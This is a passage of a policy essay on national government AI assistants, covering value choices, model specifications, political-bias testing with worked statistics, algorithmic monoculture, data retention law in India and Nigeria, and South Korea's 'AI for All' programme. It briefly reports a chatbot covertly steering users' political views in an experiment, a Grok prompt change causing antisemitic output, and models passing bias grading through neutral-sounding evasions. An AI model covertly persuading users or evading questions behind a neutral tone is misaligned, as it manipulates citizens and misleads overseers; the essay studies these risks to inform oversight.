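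Another option is for the assistant to defer to the individual user, on the grounds that adults can make up their own minds. Commercial chatbots come closest to this. The assistant would ask the mother what she means by fair and help her make her case. But she may want a message that insults the other student's caste, or may only want to hear that she is right.

The argument for neutrality is that everyone pays for the assistant, so nobody should have to fund arguments against their own beliefs. But somebody still has to decide which disputes have two sides. In India, there are two sides to the debate over reservation, the system of quotas for disadvantaged groups, but not to the question of whether Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest, may draw water from the village well. An assistant that presented both sides of the second question would help those who want to keep Dalits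 from the well.

| Whose values | What the mother might hear |
|---|---|
| The elected government's | Why the government supports reservation, and how many college places it has added |
| The constitution's and courts' | The constitution allows reservation, and the Supreme Court has generally limited caste quotas to half the places |
| Her community's | If the assistant takes her for upper-caste, the case of families who lose places; if it takes her for Dalit, the history of exclusion |
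| Her own | A question about what she means by fair, then help with a complaint |
| Neutrality | The main arguments for and against, with the evidence and no verdict |

A mixture seems better than any one of the five. The constitution could set limits, so that the assistant never treats the equal worth of castes as open to debate. Within those limits, the assistant would stay neutral on policy, and the user would choose what help she wants. People from each community would review the wording. The assistant would label the government's view as such and present it alongside others. It would then tell the mother that reservation is lawful, why people support and oppose it, and which colleges still have places.

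This mixture gives judges a lot of influence, and it won't seem neutral to a citizen who thinks the constitution is unjust. It also works badly in a country where the government controls the courts. International human rights treaties might be a better source of limits there.

### Writing the choice down

A model specification is a document that describes how a model should behave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan suggests that organisations that adapt or deploy a model may need their own specification, because they know their field better than the original developer. For example, OpenAI is unlikely to write rules about reservation, so a ministry should write them.

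The rules need to be ones that a tester can check. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from eleven documents and asked whether an assistant could keep or break each one in a single reply or action. By their criterion, 68.0% of the rules in AI companies' specifications qualified, compared with 32.3% of those in AI transparency laws and 25.4% of those in financial conduct rules. Laws mostly impose duties on organisations, so copying a statute into a specification produces a document that is hard to test. "Promote national unity" has the same problem. These rules are easier to check:

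- When a ministry and the national auditor give different figures, give both and name the sources.
- Describe people in office by the same standards as people in opposition. Apply the same rule to allegations, court cases and achievements.
- Answer basic factual questions about any politician.
- On policies that the main parties dispute, give the main arguments and no verdict, even if the user asks for one.
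- Never guess a user's caste, religion or ethnic group.

The specification also has to say which rule wins when two conflict. Otherwise, models can respond differently to the same request. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on over 300,000 requests that forced them to choose between two values. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of these requests, and the paper linked the worst disagreements to problems in OpenAI's specification.

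Worked examples help if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a reader how to handle difficult choices. A ministry should include the mother's question, with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply, and do the same for disputes such as cow slaughter in India or grazing land in Nigeria.

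The operator should publish a reason for each change to the system prompt, along with the dated versions. Outsiders also need a way to check that the published prompt is the one in use. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts in July 2025 when, as Chan reports, another unauthorised change led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. One remedy Chan discusses is hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running the model produces a signed record that outsiders can compare with the published prompt, though this might slow the service down.

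Finally, somebody outside the ministry should be able to refuse a change. A board of nine could have three members chosen by the government, three by opposition parties and three by bodies such as the human rights commission. If a change needed seven votes, at least one member from each group would have to support it. Any three members could block a good change, but the old rules would stay in force meanwhile. Urgent corrections could take effect at once and lapse after two weeks unless the board approved them. The board would still depend on auditors and courts to enforce its decisions.

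### Switzerland's charter

The clearest publicly funded example is Apertus, an open model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. Its developers' report, *Apertus* (2025), describes a Swiss AI Charter whose 11 articles cover subjects such as accuracy, preventing harm, resolving conflicts between values and keeping humans in control. The developers based the charter on values they associate with the Swiss constitution, including neutrality, consensus-building and federalism.

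The Apertus developers also used the charter to train the model. For controversial questions, they gave the full text to Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, and had it rate possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. They then trained Apertus to prefer the higher-rated answers. A ministry could copy this cheap method, but the choice of judge matters because a Chinese model interpreting Swiss values may be biased on a question about Taiwan, for example.

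The developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article of the charter. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side agreed, and the lowest figure was 92.6%, for the article on leaving professional advice to professionals. The developers take this as evidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but the evidence is weak because almost anyone would agree that a chatbot should be clear, accurate and polite. A better survey would have shown people two answers about immigration and asked which one followed the charter.

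Apertus's recommended system prompt, which the software company LM Studio reproduces, is more political. It includes the instructions to "build consensus over winner-take-all outcomes" and "support gradual, careful progress over abrupt changes". Many Swiss voters may regard these as common sense, but a Dalit campaigner who has waited decades for a change in the law would see the second as favouring opponents of that change. A government that adapts Apertus should read the prompt before using it.

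The charter's drafters plan to open it to wider participation. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Ticino's cantonal government already uses the model to translate sensitive documents, and the developers plan regular updates. Each update could change how well the model follows the charter.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is longer and has had much more testing. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the change lets models use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, so this document comes closest to having the assistant follow the individual user.

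The Model Spec also defines an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A ministry that rents the model counts as a developer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) promises that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover a ministry's assistant. Objectivity is a default that explicit instructions can override, and developers can steer the model's point of view. The Model Spec therefore wouldn't by itself stop a ministry from writing a slanted prompt, though OpenAI's separate usage policies might.

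*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model can take a side when a user asks it to, and should otherwise be objective. This rule is reasonable for a private company's chatbot but worse for a national assistant, because an opinion about reservation would seem to come from the state.

OpenAI has asked the public what it disagrees with in the new version, and says earlier feedback led to many changes. But OpenAI staff approve the final text, and nobody outside the company can block an amendment. A ministry consultation run on the same terms may improve the document without limiting the ministry's power over it.

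### Whether such documents change behaviour

A 2023 experiment is the best evidence that public consultation can change a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and maths. But the two models had similar political leanings, so consultation may do less for political balance than its supporters hope.

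Most other studies measure whether a model's behaviour matches a document, without showing that the document caused the behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the Model Spec of the time. GPT-4o complied with 72%, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests, and GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own.

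Rhodes and Singer found much lower compliance with the strictest rules in the December 2025 version. They compared models on plain requests and on requests that pushed them to break a rule. GPT-5.5 broke the rules 31.7% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. Two models from Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the document, broke them 22.0% and 23.2% of the time. After adjusting for one company's document being easier to follow, Rhodes and Singer couldn't show that any model followed its own developer's rules better than a rival's. The documents may have little effect, or they may ask for such similar things that a model trained on either would do well on both.

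The measured violation rate depends heavily on which judge grades the answers. On a sample of GPT-4o's answers to the strict tests, it was 35.0% with an Anthropic model as judge, and 22.5% and 42.5% with two other judges. The ranking of models hardly changed between judges, so a ministry can use such a test to choose between models, but it shouldn't promise parliament that its assistant is "65% compliant".

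Political rules may be harder to teach than most. In *SpecEval* (2025), GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification 79% of the time on average but did worse at avoiding political manipulation, though OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. These results are for large American models, and a small model fine-tuned in Hausa may follow a long document much less reliably, so a ministry needs to test its own assistant once it has written its specification.

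### A bias test, step by step

1. Write pairs of questions that differ only in whom they concern, such as "What has the present government done about rural roads?" and the same question about the previous one. Other pairs can compare states run by different parties, or swap one caste, religion or ethnic group for another. Ask for criticism as well as praise.
2. Have native speakers write every pair in each service language.
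3. Put each question to the complete service, in a new conversation and from an ordinary account, so that the operator can't recognise the tester. Save every answer, including refusals.
4. Replace the names of parties, leaders and places with neutral labels, and shuffle the order of the two answers.
5. Give each pair to at least three graders: a government supporter, an opposition supporter and someone who backs neither. Across the whole panel, include different castes, religions and regions. Graders record which answer is warmer, then separately mark refusals, errors and important omissions.
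6. Count the results for each language and each group of graders, and publish them.
7. Repeat the test after every update to the model, prompt, filters or document library, and several months before an election. Keep some questions secret.

The timing in the last step leaves time to fix problems. Anthropic published *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) in April, six months before the US midterms. A second, shorter test in the final weeks before an election would catch a late change to the prompt.

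Blinding won't be perfect, since a grader may recognise a famous road or scandal. It still helps, because people tend to think coverage treats their own side unfairly.

### Working out the result

Suppose most graders judge the answer about the government warmer in 240 of 400 pairs, a share of 60%. If the assistant had no leaning, the share should be close to 50%, with a standard error of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

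The result is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.025 = 4 standard errors from an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 16,000 tests.

That calculation assumes the 400 pairs are unrelated. If the testers wrote ten versions of each of 40 questions, answers to versions of the same question will resemble one another, and the test will be much less informative than one covering 400 topics. With a correlation of 0.3 between those answers, the standard error rises to about 0.048, and the same 60% is only two standard errors from 50%.

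Opposite biases in different languages can also cancel out in an overall figure. An assistant that favours the government in 60% of Hausa pairs and the opposition in 60% of Igbo pairs would score an even 50% overall. With 100 pairs in each of GovGuide's four languages, a score of 60% in one language would be only two standard errors from even. Using 400 pairs per language would require 1,600 in total. If three graders each spent four minutes on every pair, the grading would take 320 hours in total, which a ministry can manage before a national election.

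Graders should be able to record a tie. If they split 240 to 160 with no ties, the assistant often leans one way, but if they also record 600 ties, it usually doesn't lean at all. Testers should also compare graders by political affiliation. If government supporters find the government's answer warmer in 45% of pairs and opposition supporters do in 75%, the average of 60% hides their disagreement about what counts as warm.

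### Why equal warmth can be wrong

Even a solid 60% doesn't prove bias. If the present government built 9,000 of the 10,000 kilometres of road it promised, and the previous one built 4,000 of 10,000, an accurate assistant should sound more positive about the present government. A developer that forces the two answers to be equally warm hides the previous government's failure, and parties will learn that a poor record won't hurt them.

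Testers can deal with this by putting the facts in the question. For example, they can describe a state government that missed its housing target by 30%, ask the assistant to assess it, then ask again with only the party's name changed. Any consistent difference between the answers must come from the name. The cases are invented, though, so an assistant that passes may still choose facts unfairly when asked about real governments.

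For real cases, testers can agree on a short fact sheet before seeing any answers, using auditors' reports, court records and official statistics that both sides accept. They then count the errors and omissions that favour each side. If 35 of 50 mistakes favour the government, that is 70%, nearly three standard errors from an even split, and the government's better record on roads can't explain the imbalance. This is probably the fairest single measure of political bias, but it takes the most work.

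### What other test designs miss

Simpler tests are quicker but less informative. One test of Sarvam-M used 64 questions and accepted only yes-or-no answers. Anyone can repeat such a test in minutes without graders. But few people would accept a one-word answer about reservation, and the format prevents the model from refusing or explaining. It also doesn't show which facts the model would leave out of a full answer or which sources it would use. Some models tend to answer yes, so half the questions need to be reversed versions of the other half. Even then, 64 questions give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around an even split.

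AI companies test for bias using longer answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example in which testers ask a model to argue that an American health law strengthens healthcare, then to argue that the law weakens it. Anthropic's test scores how evenly the model treats the two requests, whether it acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Fortune (2025) gives that November's even-handedness scores: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4's score is a reason to test GovGuide, which uses Meta's open models, but tests built around the American left and right don't measure how a model treats Nigeria's parties.

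Anthropic acknowledged that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that the company was moving its model into line with current political demands in the US. A ministry could do the same with a national assistant, since its idea of the political centre may shift with the party in power.

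AI graders can also miss a polite evasion. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade some of the answers, its grades differed most from the original ones on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. A national assistant could pass in the same way if it explained the government's record fully but answered questions about the opposition with "this is a complex subject".

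| Test | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forced yes or no | Large, consistent leanings on policy | Refusals, tone, omissions, sources |
| AI companies' paired prompts | Unequal effort, one-sided refusals | Omissions common to both answers, choice of sources, local politics |
| Matched questions with human graders | Different warmth by party, group or language | Differences that the facts justify |
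| Fact sheet and count of sources | Errors, omissions and one-sided sources | Tone |

Under another standard in Anthropic's system prompt for Claude, the model should describe a political view well enough that its supporters would accept the description. A ministry could test this directly by asking 30 supporters and 30 critics of reservation to rate the assistant's account of their own side. If supporters recognise their argument and critics find a weak version of theirs, the assistant isn't neutral, even if both accounts are equally long and polite.

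The ministry should be suspicious of a test that never finds a problem. Chan warns that pressure to show compliance could lead developers to make rules vague or leave out the difficult ones. The board would have good reason to ask for the assistant's answers if the rule on office-holders disappeared from the specification shortly before an election, or if a bias score were published without the test questions.

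## Limiting the risks when most citizens rely on one system

An assistant can pass every test of accuracy, safety and political balance and still be risky for a country to rely on, because some dangers grow with the number of users. A single error can reach everyone who asks the same question. A slight slant, repeated for years, might shift public opinion. The operator builds up a central record of what citizens ask, and the government may be unable to replace its supplier. The remedies for these four risks sometimes conflict. For example, hiring a second supplier reduces dependence on the first but gives two companies access to citizens' questions.

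### How close any country is

No national assistant yet reaches anything close to a majority of citizens. Even if each of Sarvam's two million daily conversations in India were with a different person, they would involve about 0.14% of the population. Kisan e-Mitra is far smaller, Bhashini mostly works behind other services, and GovGuide launched without any user figures.

The systems that most citizens come closest to relying on are foreign. ChatGPT has 330 million monthly users in India, a little under a quarter of the population. Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026) reports that about half of South Korea's 51 million people used generative AI apps in February 2026, and that nearly 23 million used ChatGPT. That is 45% of the population and about nine in ten users of such apps.

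A ministry needs a better measure of reliance than user numbers, which include people who open the app only once a month. It could survey people about how they last found out about a fee or a benefit, and what they would have done if that source had been unavailable. Respondents who used the assistant and would otherwise have done nothing depend on it.

### One error that reaches everyone

Suppose 10 million people use an assistant and it fails 1% of them, or 100,000 people. If the cause is an old price list, asking again won't help, because the assistant will read the same list. Now suppose all of them can also ask a second system, which fails 1% of users too. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the number of people whom both fail is:

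10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,000

Real systems don't fail independently. Developers train on much of the same web text, and N-ATLAS and GovGuide both use Meta's models. Two assistants with nothing else in common will still give the same wrong fee if they both retrieve it from the passport office's website. All the models tested in NaijaFacts did badly on Nigerian statistics. Every speech recogniser will perform poorly on a dialect with few recordings.

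A correlation *r* between the two systems' errors changes the sum. If each fails a share *p* of users, the share that both fail is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 0.3, that is 0.307%, or about 31,000 people. The second system still gives a right answer to two-thirds of the people the first one failed, but 31 times as many people are left without one as the simple calculation suggests.

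A second system helps only the people who use it, and someone who is confidently told the wrong fee has little reason to check. If one in twenty people checks, about 95,000 of every 100,000 given the wrong answer will leave with it, however good the second system is. The operator should therefore do the checking, by sending each question to a model from another developer and comparing the key facts in the two answers. If each model gets 1% of questions wrong, independently of the other, they would disagree on about 2%. For a service that gets 8,000 questions a day, as Kisan e-Mitra did, that is roughly 160 disagreements, which two or three people could review. This method misses any error that both models make in the same way, and staff will waste some time on answers that differ only in wording.

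Relying on one system does make mistakes easier to correct. If the assistant uses an old price list, one correction fixes the answer for everybody the same day once somebody notices, whereas the same mistake in ten assistants would have to be found in each one.

### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can do harm without any shared disaster, even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. The usual view is that monoculture leads to better decisions in normal times, at the risk of an occasional shared disaster.

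In one model of hiring, two employers each hire one person. Each can rank the applicants independently or use a shared ranking from an algorithm. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. In an example with invented numbers, there are three applicants and only one is any good. An employer's own judgement ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

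- If both employers use the algorithm, they work down the same list, so one of them hires her unless the list puts her last. That happens 85% of the time.
- If both use their own judgement, the first to choose hires her 60% of the time. When that fails, the other hires her 70% of the time: 60% because it ranks her first, and 10% because it ranks her second, behind the person who has just been hired. The total is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 88%.

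If either employer alone gave up the algorithm, its chance of hiring the good applicant would fall from 42.5% to 40.5%. Both therefore use it, and she is more likely to go without a job.

Most questions to a national assistant don't involve competition for something scarce. One citizen learning the right passport fee doesn't stop others from learning it. The welfare loss from relying on one system matters more if a government lets the assistant rank people for scarce training places or loans, though even then it may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture, in which employers rely on the same algorithm, doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

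An average can hide serious harm to particular people, though. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that when employers share an algorithm, an applicant it scores poorly may be rejected by all of them. If the pension office, the bank and the clinic all use the same speech recogniser, a caller from northern Karnataka whose speech it transcribes wrongly will have trouble with all three.

### Gradual influence on opinion

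AI systems can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human tried to change someone's mind about a British policy. The humans included champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

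The AI systems seem to have beaten the debaters by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and included far more factual claims. When the researchers held them to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had been coached. That may be mildly reassuring about voice services, since reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, but the study didn't test speech. Less reassuringly, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

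Ordinary use gives a chatbot far fewer chances to persuade someone than a conversation devoted to persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. When responses were treated as votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point shift includes zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

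The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. People who were likely to hear the argument more often were no more persuaded than the others. Users were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

Neither experiment tested an assistant that people regard as the voice of the state, and there are reasons to think such an assistant would have different effects. People call a national assistant to talk about government programmes, so it would usually have a chance to influence their views. Velez and colleagues came closer to this situation in another part of their work, where they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved about five times as far as in the covert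 campaign, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A citizen who asks about a housing scheme and hears only its successes is in a similar position.

A national assistant could also run for years, and a user who needs it to claim a benefit can't stop using it even if it seems biased. But people who distrust their government may discount whatever its assistant tells them. Both experiments were in rich countries, and neither measured the effect of leaving facts out.

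A ministry can get better evidence without experimenting on people's political views. If it introduces the assistant in some districts before others, in random order, an independent university can survey both groups about how satisfied they are with a programme and what they know about it. Rising satisfaction without better knowledge would be a warning sign. As Velez and colleagues note, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so regular outside audits can also find it. This is harder if the assistant knows who is calling and can tailor its answers.

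### What a record of questions reveals

People ask an assistant things they wouldn't tell an official, such as where to collect HIV medicine, whether a lender can have them arrested, or what the penalty is for joining a banned protest. A single question may reveal little, because people ask on behalf of relatives or out of curiosity, but a series of questions reveals much more. Someone who asks about a late period, then clinic opening hours, then abortion law has disclosed a probable pregnancy.

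The questions a person asks the assistant become a file on that person once the operator links them to a phone or identity number. Nigeria requires people to link their SIM cards to their national identity numbers, and Indian phone companies have to verify their customers' identity, so in both countries a phone number can usually be traced to a named person. Shared phones cause errors, since a wife's questions may end up in her husband's file.

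Operators often claim to protect callers' identities by replacing each phone number with a scrambled code called a hash. This gives little protection, because the same number always produces the same code. India has about four billion possible mobile numbers, and a single graphics card can compute the codes for all of them in seconds and look for a match. The operator needs to mix a secret key into each hash, store the key separately and replace it often. A recording of a caller's voice can also identify her.

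### State exemptions in India and Nigeria

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act and Nigeria's Data Protection Act, both from 2023, make exceptions for the state, and India's exceptions are wider.

| | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Security and policing | The central government can exempt a state body from the whole Act, on grounds such as public order | Authorities escape many duties, but must still follow the basic principles and have a lawful basis |
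| Deleting data | State bodies need not delete data when its purpose ends, or when a citizen asks | Deletion rights apply unless an exemption does |
| Health and political opinions | No special protection | Treated as sensitive, with stricter conditions |
| Regulator | A board whose members the central government appoints | A commission attached to the ministry that launched GovGuide |

The Indian exception for deletion is the most important one for a national assistant, because it doesn't depend on any claim about security. A ministry can keep a question about debt for twenty years just because nobody deleted it. Rules the government issued in November 2025 also require organisations to keep personal data and logs for at least a year, partly so that authorities can request them. An operator that wants to delete questions after 30 days therefore needs legal advice on whether it may. Under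 the same rules, most of the Act's duties were due to start only in May 2027.

Nigeria's law is better as written, but its regulator would have to enforce it against its own parent ministry. Neither law prevents a ministry from accepting stricter limits in the assistant's contract, and the contract is probably the quickest way to get them.

### Whether people ask less when they feel watched

The best evidence on how surveillance affects what people look up comes from the period around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by at least a fifth. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the news. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble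 with the US government and, outside the United States, for personally sensitive terms as well.

That last result matters most here, because a national assistant is more likely to receive questions about illness than about terrorism. But both studies compare periods before and after one event, so other news could explain part of the change. Neither study involved a chatbot, India or Nigeria.

An operator can test whether asking callers to identify themselves deters sensitive questions. For a few days, it would ask a random half of callers to identify themselves before they speak and let the other half ask anonymously, then compare the share of questions about health, debt and complaints. With 10,000 calls in each half, a difference between 6% for anonymous callers and 5% for identified callers would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It would mean that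 about a sixth of the identified callers with these questions had gone without an answer or looked for one elsewhere.

### The case that a national assistant widens choice

Supporters can reply that citizens already depend on a few foreign companies. Hundreds of millions of Indians send questions to OpenAI and Google but can't vote out either company's managers, and the US government can suspend foreign access to a model overnight. An Indian or Nigerian assistant would give people another option and could do things that foreign ones can't. South Korea's plan prioritises public agents for services that foreign platforms lack, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026).

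At present, a national assistant that 1% of people use makes a market dominated by ChatGPT less concentrated. But a state can act on what it learns from users in ways a company can't. OpenAI may know that a man is behind on his debts, but it can't stop his pension or send the police. A national assistant widens choice only while people can get their benefits without using it. A ministry that closes its counters or accepts applications only through the assistant reduces choice.

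### South Korea's free assistant for everyone

South Korea is about to offer such a service to its whole population. On 13 July 2026, the science ministry opened bidding for a free, unlimited chatbot and a public-service agent that can find benefits and file applications for the user. Stan (2026) reports in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* that the programme runs through 2030 and requires at least 50% domestic models. In late August the ministry chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. It is supplying each group with 512 Nvidia B200 chips, according to 서 (2026) in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*.

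The closed trial planned for September began on 16 October, according to 유 (2026) in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*. The public launch is due on 15 December, and the science minister promises quality on a par with global services, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Because the trial was closed, the public will first be able to check that claim at the launch. Given HyperClovaX's results in the Seoul study, the companies may have started well behind those global services.

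All three services will carry the name "AI for All" alongside their own names. People will reach SK Telecom's by phone call and text message, Kakao's through the messaging app KakaoTalk, and KT's through television and other means (김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*).

Whether an operator meets the 50% rule depends on what the ministry counts. Suppose an operator sends 60% of questions to a Korean model and the hardest 40% to a foreign one, and the hard questions take 3,000 tokens each instead of 300. The Korean model then handles 60% of the questions but only 13% of the tokens, so the operator would meet a rule that counted questions and fail one that counted tokens. A government that copies the rule should specify the unit and add a more relevant test of dependence, such as running the whole service for a day without any foreign model.

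South Korea hasn't settled who will pay. On 1 December, President Lee Jae-myung opposed making the service completely free, because he wanted people to recognise its value. One idea under discussion is to refund the fee in local currency (최, 2026, *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*). A day later, his science minister was still promising a free service. The government is also considering vouchers, partly to encourage the companies to compete (이데일리, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토*). Vouchers that people could spend on any of the three services would encourage this competition.

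Lee's other proposal, a "data dividend", would reward people more the more they use the service (박 (2026), in *[종합] 李대통령 "'모두의 AI' 많이 쓰면 혜택"…'데이터 배당' 제안*). It would be a mistake on privacy grounds, because somebody would have to record how much each person asks, and the payment would encourage people to bring every question to the same place.

The record could become unusually sensitive because SK Telecom plans to connect its service to an identity-checking system, 83 kinds of official certificate and health records. *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) reports that a government agency was still discussing privacy and safety measures with the companies less than three weeks before the launch. It also reports that the services will start mainly as chatbots, with specialised agents following in 2027. That order is sensible because an agent that makes a mistake may file the wrong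 application rather than just give a wrong answer.

Choosing three suppliers is the best feature of the programme, but all three may not stay. Kakao can reach about 48 million KakaoTalk users in a country of 51 million, so one service could easily take most of the market. The president's policy chief has said that the state will bear the early risk and withdraw once the market can sustain itself (최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장*). Unlimited free use is expensive, and Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, reported doubts about its cost from the start. If only one company can afford to continue without support, South Korea will be left with a single supplier after subsidising three.

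### Which remedy helps with which risk

| Remedy | Shared errors | Influence on opinion | Records | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Helps if their models and documents differ | Helps people who compare answers | Can make things worse | Helps most |
| Common interfaces | Little help; a shared gateway can fail | Little help | Depends on what passes through | Makes switching faster |
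| Storage limits | Make errors harder to trace | Make it harder to tailor answers to a person | Help most | Leave less data to move |
| Staffed offices | Help if staff use other sources | Offer another account | Let people ask without a log | Keep urgent services going |

A ministry should measure how much a second supplier would help before paying for one. It can give both systems the same 1,000 questions and count how many both get wrong. Suppose the main system gets 200 wrong and the other gets 250 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 50 of the same questions, and the second system would correctly answer 150 that the main system got wrong. If both miss the same 150, the second system adds only 50 correct answers, and the money might be better spent on the document library. Each extra supplier also needs accuracy, safety and bias tests in every language. For a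 language such as Igbo, only one supplier may be good enough to hire. A small country could reasonably pay for one main system and keep a tested open-weight model ready on its own computers.

**Common interfaces.** The government should own the helpline's phone number, the document library and the test questions, and should publish one technical standard for connecting a model to them. It can then replace the model without changing the number citizens call. However, these shared parts could become a single point of failure. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 South Korean state systems, including Government24, the main portal for public services. SK Telecom's certificates depend on Government24, and three competing assistants that all used it would have lost the ability to provide certificates at the same time. The ministry should keep a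 second copy of the most important documents at another site and practise using it.

A thief or a future government can misuse only the records that the operator still holds, so it is safest not to make a record at all. The assistant should ask for identification only when a task needs it, such as checking a payment, and not for a question about a passport fee. A service that gets 8,000 questions a day holds 240,000 of them if it deletes each after 30 days, and 14.6 million if it keeps them for five years.

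Short retention limits make it harder to investigate a wrong answer. One compromise is to keep transcripts for a few months under random numbers and have a separate body hold the list matching the numbers to callers. The operator could then study errors without knowing who asked, and a caller who complained could ask that body to find her conversation. The contract should ban the use of transcripts for policing without a court order, and the operator should publish how many orders it receives. If there are never any figures to publish, or officials start asking for "everyone who asked about" a subject, the limits have probably failed.

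**Staffed offices.** Offices help people whom the assistant can't understand, and their staff are often the first to notice its mistakes, such as when visitors keep arriving with the wrong fee. But offices can't replace a popular assistant during an outage. If it served a million people a day and each needed ten minutes with a person instead, offices would need nearly 28,000 staff. The ministry should therefore decide in advance whom to serve first, such as people whose benefits have stopped, and offer everyone else recorded answers.

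An office also has to be a source of information independent of the assistant. If a citizen in Maharashtra gets a wrong answer from a helpline built on Sarvam's model and then asks a clerk who looks it up in Indus, she may hear the same mistake twice and reasonably believe it. Clerks should check the original rule or price list. A ministry that counts every avoided visit as a saving will be tempted to cut the offices as soon as the assistant becomes popular. It should first find out who still visits them and why.

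## Making someone answerable when the assistant is wrong

A citizen who gets bad advice at a government counter can complain to the official's superior. Complaining about a national assistant is harder, because the same government may fund it, own part of the company behind it, buy it, use it and regulate it. An official who admits that the assistant made a serious mistake may be criticising their own ministry's purchase and rules.

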